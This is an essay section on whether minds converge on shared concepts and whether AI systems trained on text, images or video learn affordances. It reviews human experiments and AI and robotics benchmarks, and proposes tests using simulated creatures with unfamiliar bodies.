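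Having more senses can also reduce agreement. Berke and colleagues note that an animal that can perceive more dimensions than it has tasks can devote a separate dimension to each task and tune it to that task's payoffs. Von Uexküll's tick, which uses one cue for letting go and another for boring in, comes close to this. Berke and colleagues allow that interface theory may be right about animals with few goals, such as dung beetles. Their simulations support shared perception for creatures that use the same few channels for many different goals, as humans use vision.

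### Shared variables, boundaries and ways of learning

Agents could converge by using the same variables, such as width; by drawing boundaries at the same values, such as 50 centimetres; or by being able to learn one another's boundaries when they need to. Much of the disagreement comes from treating evidence for one of these as evidence for another.

The strongest case is for shared variables, such as distance. A commenter on Harwood's essay observes that people have measured distance in metres, yards, cubits and stadia. If human culture started again, it would probably produce different units, but people would still measure distance and think that trees are taller than grass. Honeybees also use distance, since they change the form of their dance when food is beyond a certain distance from the hive.

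Wentworth's prediction that natural abstractions form a discrete set is plausible for variables, since few useful quantities lie halfway between width and weight. But it fails for boundaries that depend on bodies. The narrow-shouldered woman and the broad-shouldered man in Franchak and Adolph's doorway experiment had different limits, and someone with shoulders of intermediate width would probably have a limit in between. A population whose bodies vary continuously will use a continuum of boundaries. Wentworth can keep the prediction by excluding such boundaries from the natural set, but then the hypothesis doesn't cover many everyday concepts of action.

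Existing AI systems provide less evidence for shared variables than they may seem to. Image-recognition networks with different designs often learn similar detectors for edges and curves. In 2026 a critic with a background in physics objected that most such networks have learned from the same sort of data. People chose what to photograph and built the cameras to record light that human eyes can see. Adding satellite images and medical scans would broaden the data, but people also designed the instruments that produce them. This is a serious objection to treating networks' agreement about chairs as evidence about all possible minds. The objection is weaker for edges, because detecting edges is an efficient way to encode almost any image.

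The same critic doubts that even a gas has summaries that don't depend on the observer. To calculate its entropy, physicists have to decide how finely to divide its possible states, so some choices do remain open. The critic also points out that temperature corresponds to the average kinetic energy of the molecules in a simple gas, but doesn't in a box of radiation. This second point seems less damaging, because a gas and a box of radiation in thermal contact exchange heat until their temperatures match. Anyone who wants to predict the exchange has a reason to use one variable for both.

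Agents have less reason to agree on boundaries. They may still agree because their bodies or goals are alike, as with two adults of the same build, or because the world changes sharply at some point, as water does when it freezes. Harwood reports Alex Altair's suggestion that agreement might be a matter of degree, where small changes in goals change an agent's abstractions only slightly and it takes enormously different goals to change them a lot. That would give "natural" a useful meaning without requiring every agent to agree, but someone would first have to define similarity between goals and between sets of concepts.

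Capable agents can often learn one another's categories even when they don't share them. Some deafblind people understand speech by resting a hand on the speaker's face and throat, so they can learn words through a different sense. People have also learned to interpret honeybee dances. Harwood replies that this took years of study by people who wanted to understand bees, and that calling the result natural convergence is misleading. That seems right if convergence means having the same concepts by default. But their success suggests that human concepts of direction and distance were already close to what the dances convey.

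Shared variables make this kind of learning much easier. Suppose an observer wants to know which of eight step heights an infant can climb, and knows that the infant can climb the lowest but not the highest. If the observer thinks in terms of height and assumes that the infant can climb everything below some limit, there are seven possible limits, and three well-chosen trials are enough to find the right one. If the observer treats the eight steps as unrelated, the infant has to try each of the remaining six.

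## Do systems trained to predict come to represent affordances?

Developers train language models mainly to predict the next word of a text. A model trained this way has never climbed stairs. It learns about them from the writing of people who built or climbed them, or from photographs and videos. If a learner can pick up affordances from secondhand information, systems trained on text, images or video should learn them without a body.

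### Leaves, water and placemats

In 2000 the psychologists Arthur Glenberg and David Robertson argued that statistics about words could not capture affordances. They asked people to rate sentences about unusual uses of ordinary things. In one story, a camper who has forgotten her pillow fills an old sweater with leaves. In another version, she fills it with water. Readers see at once that the leaves would work and the water wouldn't, although few have read about either. Latent semantic analysis, a method that treats words as similar if they occur in similar passages, scored the sensible and silly versions about the same.

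Cameron Jones, Tyler Chang and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2022 with newer language models. Only GPT-3, the largest of them, distinguished the two kinds of sentence, and its scores accounted for about a third of the difference in people's ratings.

Roboticists were already using such knowledge. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, describes SayCan, a system that Google researchers released in April 2022. A language model broke a chore such as cleaning up a spill into steps, using general knowledge such as the fact that a placemat makes a poor rag. A separate component, rather than the language model, estimated the robot's chance of succeeding at each step from where it was. This component was trained on robots' attempts. SayCan multiplied its estimate by the language model's score for how useful the step would be. Suppose the language model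 gives "pick up the sponge" 0.6 for usefulness and "pick up the rag" 0.3, but the sponge is on a high shelf, so the robot's chances of success are 0.2 for the sponge and 0.9 for the rag. The products are 0.12 and 0.27, so the robot picks up the rag.

Current language models know far more than GPT-3 did, but they can't always apply what they know to a scene in front of them. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested five recent Claude models in six everyday situations. The models nearly always behaved well in written versions. When they controlled a simulated robot in the same situations, they often failed to understand their surroundings, and one of them, Haiku 5.5, brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. Bhamidipaty and colleagues designed the situations to bring out failures, so these rates don't show how often the models would fail in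 everyday use, but the gap between the written and simulated versions is large. A model can learn from text that knives are dangerous for toddlers, but a robot's controller also has to recognise the knife and the toddler through a camera.

### Lakes, paths and swimming pools

*Representation of locomotive action affordances in human behavior* (Bartnik, Groen and colleagues, 2025) compares how people and neural networks represent the ways of moving that a place allows. The researchers showed people photographs of real indoor and outdoor places and had them mark which of six ways of moving, such as walking, swimming and climbing, each place allowed. They also measured brain activity with functional MRI, which tracks changes in blood flow, and recorded the internal activity of neural networks given the same photographs.

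A brain scan and a network's activity have no units in common, so the researchers compared them indirectly, with a method called representational similarity analysis. For each system, they listed how different its responses were for every pair of pictures, then measured how well two lists correlated. The lists depend on what is being compared. A forest lake is similar to a forest path if people judge by objects, because both scenes contain trees, but similar to an indoor swimming pool if they judge by what a person can do there. If the brain's list correlates with the list from people's action judgements, places that allow the same movements tend to produce similar brain activity.

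Bartnik and colleagues found such a correlation in the parts of the visual cortex that respond to scenes. It remained after they accounted for objects, surface materials, scene type and overall layout, and it didn't depend on the task people did in the scanner. The places fell into distinct clusters based on people's own judgements, and describing these clusters took at least three dimensions.

Bartnik and colleagues tested networks trained to classify objects or scenes and others trained on a range of visual tasks. All of them matched people's representations of affordances less closely than people's representations of objects. Training a network directly on affordance labels brought it closer to people's judgements, as did using a language model's numerical encodings of text about affordances, but none of the networks fully matched people. GPT-4 was also worse than people at predicting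 the possible actions, according to Republikein's *Affordances in the brain*, though GPT-4 dates from 2023 and its successors are much better at interpreting images.

This is weaker evidence against the prediction-based account than it may seem, because most of the networks had learned to name things, not to predict what will happen next. The method also measures resemblance, so it can miss information that doesn't shape the overall pattern. A network might represent the lake and the forest path similarly and still have one small component that responds to water deep enough to swim in. Anyone who knew about that component could use it to tell whether a scene allows swimming.

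The improvement with training fits this reading. People supplied the labels, but the networks had to connect them with something in the photographs, so the photographs must have contained at least some of the relevant information. The networks organised that information by affordance only when people supplied the categories.

Some of what the labels add may have little to do with physics. In the University of Amsterdam's *What the human brain can do that AI can't* (2025), Iris Groen, who worked on the study, gives the example of a self-driving car that has to tell a bike path from a driveway. Many bike paths are wide enough for a car, and cars stay off them mostly because of law and custom. A network would have to learn that from signs, markings and human behaviour.

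Two other experiments compare action and prediction more directly. In *Action information is integrated into entorhinal representations of conceptual space*, people moved through an abstract set of states, each of which allowed certain actions. Activity in the right entorhinal cortex, a region involved in navigation and memory, was more similar for states that shared more actions. This remained true after the researchers controlled for how many possible next states the two states had in common. The effect was modest and did not appear on the left side, but it suggests that the brain can group situations by the available actions, separately from where those actions lead.

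*Brain alignment of reasoning and action representations from vision-language and action models* (2026) compared an AI model trained on images and text with one tuned for action. The researchers recorded 32 people playing video games and tried to work out, from each model's internal activity, which of six actions a player was mostly using. On a measure that weights all six actions equally, guessing would score 16.7 per cent. The image-and-text model scored 34.2 per cent and the action-tuned model 36.2 per cent. This gap was much smaller than the differences between players, so tuning for action added little, and both scores were modest. In ordinary accuracy, both models were right about half the time, but always guessing the most common action would have been right 47.5 per cent of the time. A player's actions are also only a rough guide to what the game affords, since a player who goes left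 could often have gone right.

### Models that move robots

Controlling a robot is a stricter test than labelling a picture, because a mistaken judgement about what the robot can do usually ends in failure. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested general language models on ten household and light-industrial tasks. The models controlled a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. For each task, a model had five practice episodes, from which it could keep only its own notes and code. It was then tested on ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts.

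The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of its 100 episodes, compared with 43 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 41 for GPT-6.2 Sol. Astra always succeeded at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart. Every model walked the robot to its goal in every navigation episode. But in 90 attempts to load a dishwasher, the models together got only five dishes into the rack. No model finished with any laundry in the washing machine.

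Five practice episodes is very little action data. According to Williams, RT-2, the Google model that first combined vision, language and robot control in 2023, learned from 130,000 robot demonstrations. Astra can also direct a robot arm by specifying exact gripper positions, whereas earlier language models gave general instructions to a specialised controller. In autumn 2026, Astra briefly led one ranking of robot-control models, ahead of systems built for the purpose. Williams adds that it pauses for seconds at a time to plan its next movement, which is too slow for most jobs.

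The robot's controls matter too. In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) tested several earlier models, including on the same type of humanoid. When the models had to manage the joints themselves, none got the robot up from the floor. The best model completed 5.5 per cent of its kitchen tasks when it controlled a robot arm directly. The models did far better when a pretrained controller handled the movements and they only supervised it. The newer models were also better at recognising that a movement the controller proposed was going to fail. This is a judgement about an affordance, though the models could seldom have carried out the movement themselves. They resemble a baserunner who can tell that a fielder won't reach the ball.

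Knowing what a thing is for isn't enough to know where to hold it. 华尔街见闻's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, a Chinese news report on a simulated contest called RoboColiseum, describes a model that recognised a cooking pot but gripped it awkwardly. When instructed to hold the handles, it lifted the pot steadily with both hands. The handles had been in view all along, so the hint added only which part of the pot mattered for lifting.

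In another trial the organisers withheld the description of the robot's gripper, and the model kept struggling with how to position it. The missing information was about the body, like the leg length of an unknown climber. The four general models in the contest beat specialised robot-control systems at following instructions and understanding space, but all four did worse than the best specialised system at operations such as opening doors and pouring. One possible reason is that writers and photographers record much more about where things are than about how hard to push them. Slow control and poor precision could also explain this.

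Google DeepMind's robot models learn from robots as well as from people. In *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, Parada (2026) introduced the latest model in November as the company's most capable vision-language-action model, which turns images and instructions directly into movements. 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a trial on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. A humanoid robot picked metal brackets out of bulk bins and placed them in containers in the order the line needed them. It succeeded 96 per cent of the time, but DeepMind didn't disclose the number of attempts.

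The amount of action data behind that figure is harder to determine. *Gemini Robotics* (2025), the report on the first model in the series, lists a dataset of diverse robot actions among the training data. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026), the technical summary of a smaller relative of the November model, mentions images, text, and robot sensor and action data, but gives no amounts. In its tests on robots the model had never controlled, success rose with more hours of training per task, from 24 to 76 per cent on one robot and from 7 to 53 per cent on another. The previous version reached only 33 per cent on the first and 7 per cent on the second.

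Parada (2026) says in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* that adapting to a new two-armed robot typically takes fewer than 200 examples. That is far fewer than RT-2's 130,000, so most of what the model needs must carry over from its earlier training. But the gains from 24 to 76 per cent and from 7 to 53 per cent came with data from the new robots.

Researchers can also use prediction to identify affordances without moving a robot. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, the Gemini Robotics Team (2025) used a video model to simulate what would happen when a robot followed a given policy, and judged the policy by the simulated results. If the predicted video shows the gripper closing on a mug and the mug rising, the model has in effect predicted that the mug is graspable for that robot. But someone has to check the video to learn this, and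 the model could predict every frame correctly without grouping mugs with other graspable things.

### Whose categories are they?

A system could pass these tests in two ways. It might work out what a body can do with an object from the object's shape and the body's build. Or it might absorb conclusions that people had already reached and left records of. People call chairs seats, photograph each other sitting on them, and upload videos of toddlers on stairs. A model trained to predict these records has to predict the behavior of the people who made them, and can learn human categories in the process, even if it would never have derived them from physics alone.

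The objects are also made for people. As Parada put it, "the world is built for human movements". Shelves, pianos and dishwashers suit human arms and hands, and the Unitree G1 is shaped like a person, so a model that treated the robot as a small person would often be right. The Mercedes-Benz robot also worked on a line laid out for human workers.

People can still pass on information about affordances, including through text. Someone who has never seen a staircase could learn from a building code roughly which steps suit adults. The problem concerns the other half of the question, whether anything but the agent picks out the category. If people have already picked out the category and written it down, finding it in a model tells us almost nothing about this. We would expect the same result under Bosch and colleagues' hypothesis that minds agree to the extent that their surroundings and goals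 overlap.

The example of using a sweater full of leaves as a pillow is some evidence that models do more than repeat human judgments. Hardly anyone has written about this use, so a model that gets it right is probably combining facts about leaves, water and wool. But the example still involves a human head. A model could be very good at judging new combinations of objects and still represent only what a human body can do with them.

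### Testing an unfamiliar body

One way to separate the two explanations is to ask about a body that people haven't written about. Warren's formula for the highest climbable step, *R* = *L* + *L*₁ − *L*₂, makes this easy, because the limit depends on where the knee is as well as on the length of the leg. Imagine two simulated creatures whose legs are 80 centimetres long, like those of the person in the earlier example, but whose knees are in different places:

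| Climber | Thigh | Lower leg | Limit from the formula | Limit at the human ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 35 cm | 45 cm | 70 cm | 70 cm |
| High-kneed creature | 30 cm | 50 cm | 60 cm | 70 cm |
| Mid-kneed creature | 40 cm | 40 cm | 80 cm | 70 cm |

The experimenters would show a model each creature walking on level ground, or give it the measurements, and then ask about steps of many heights. A physics simulation would determine the right answers, because the formula ignores strength and balance. A model that had only learned how high people can step for their leg length would put every creature's limit at about 70 centimetres, while one that worked from the mechanics would put the limits near 60 and 80 centimetres.

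Answers in between would be informative too. If a model places the high-kneed creature's limit at *b* centimetres, the weight it gives to the human ratio is

*w* = (*b* − 60) / (70 − 60)

so a limit of 68 would mean a weight of 0.8. Using two creatures guards against a model that is merely cautious. Caution would lower both limits, whereas relying on the human ratio makes the first too high and the second too low.

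Berman and colleagues' tests contain parts of such an experiment. In one task, a robot dog has to get past a series of walls with gaps of different widths, so the model needs information about the robot's width. The task resembles Franchak and Adolph's doorway experiment, but with a different body. However, the robot dog is a commercial product, and a model might have learned its dimensions from a catalogue. Standard control problems also appear often in training data, so for their simpler tests Berman and colleagues invented a pinball-like game that no model had been trained on. The creatures' bodies would also have to be new to the models.

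A model that passed would show that it could use information about the step and the body to work out which steps that body can climb. But the question "can it climb this?" already supplies the category. To find out whether a predictor would form the category unprompted, experimenters would have to train it without any human records. They could train two video predictors from scratch on simulated steps whose heights vary smoothly from 40 to 80 centimetres. One would see high-kneed creatures trying to climb the steps, and the other would see only balls rolling off them.

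The experimenters could then show each predictor pictures of steps without the creature and compare its internal activity across them, as Bartnik and colleagues did for photographs. If a predictor divides steps at the creature's limit of 60 centimetres, its responses to steps of 58 and 62 centimetres should differ more than its responses to steps of 54 and 58. That division would help the first predictor predict whether a creature ends up on top of a step, since it can climb 58 centimetres but not 62. The second predictor needs only the exact height, because a ball falls a little further from each higher step.
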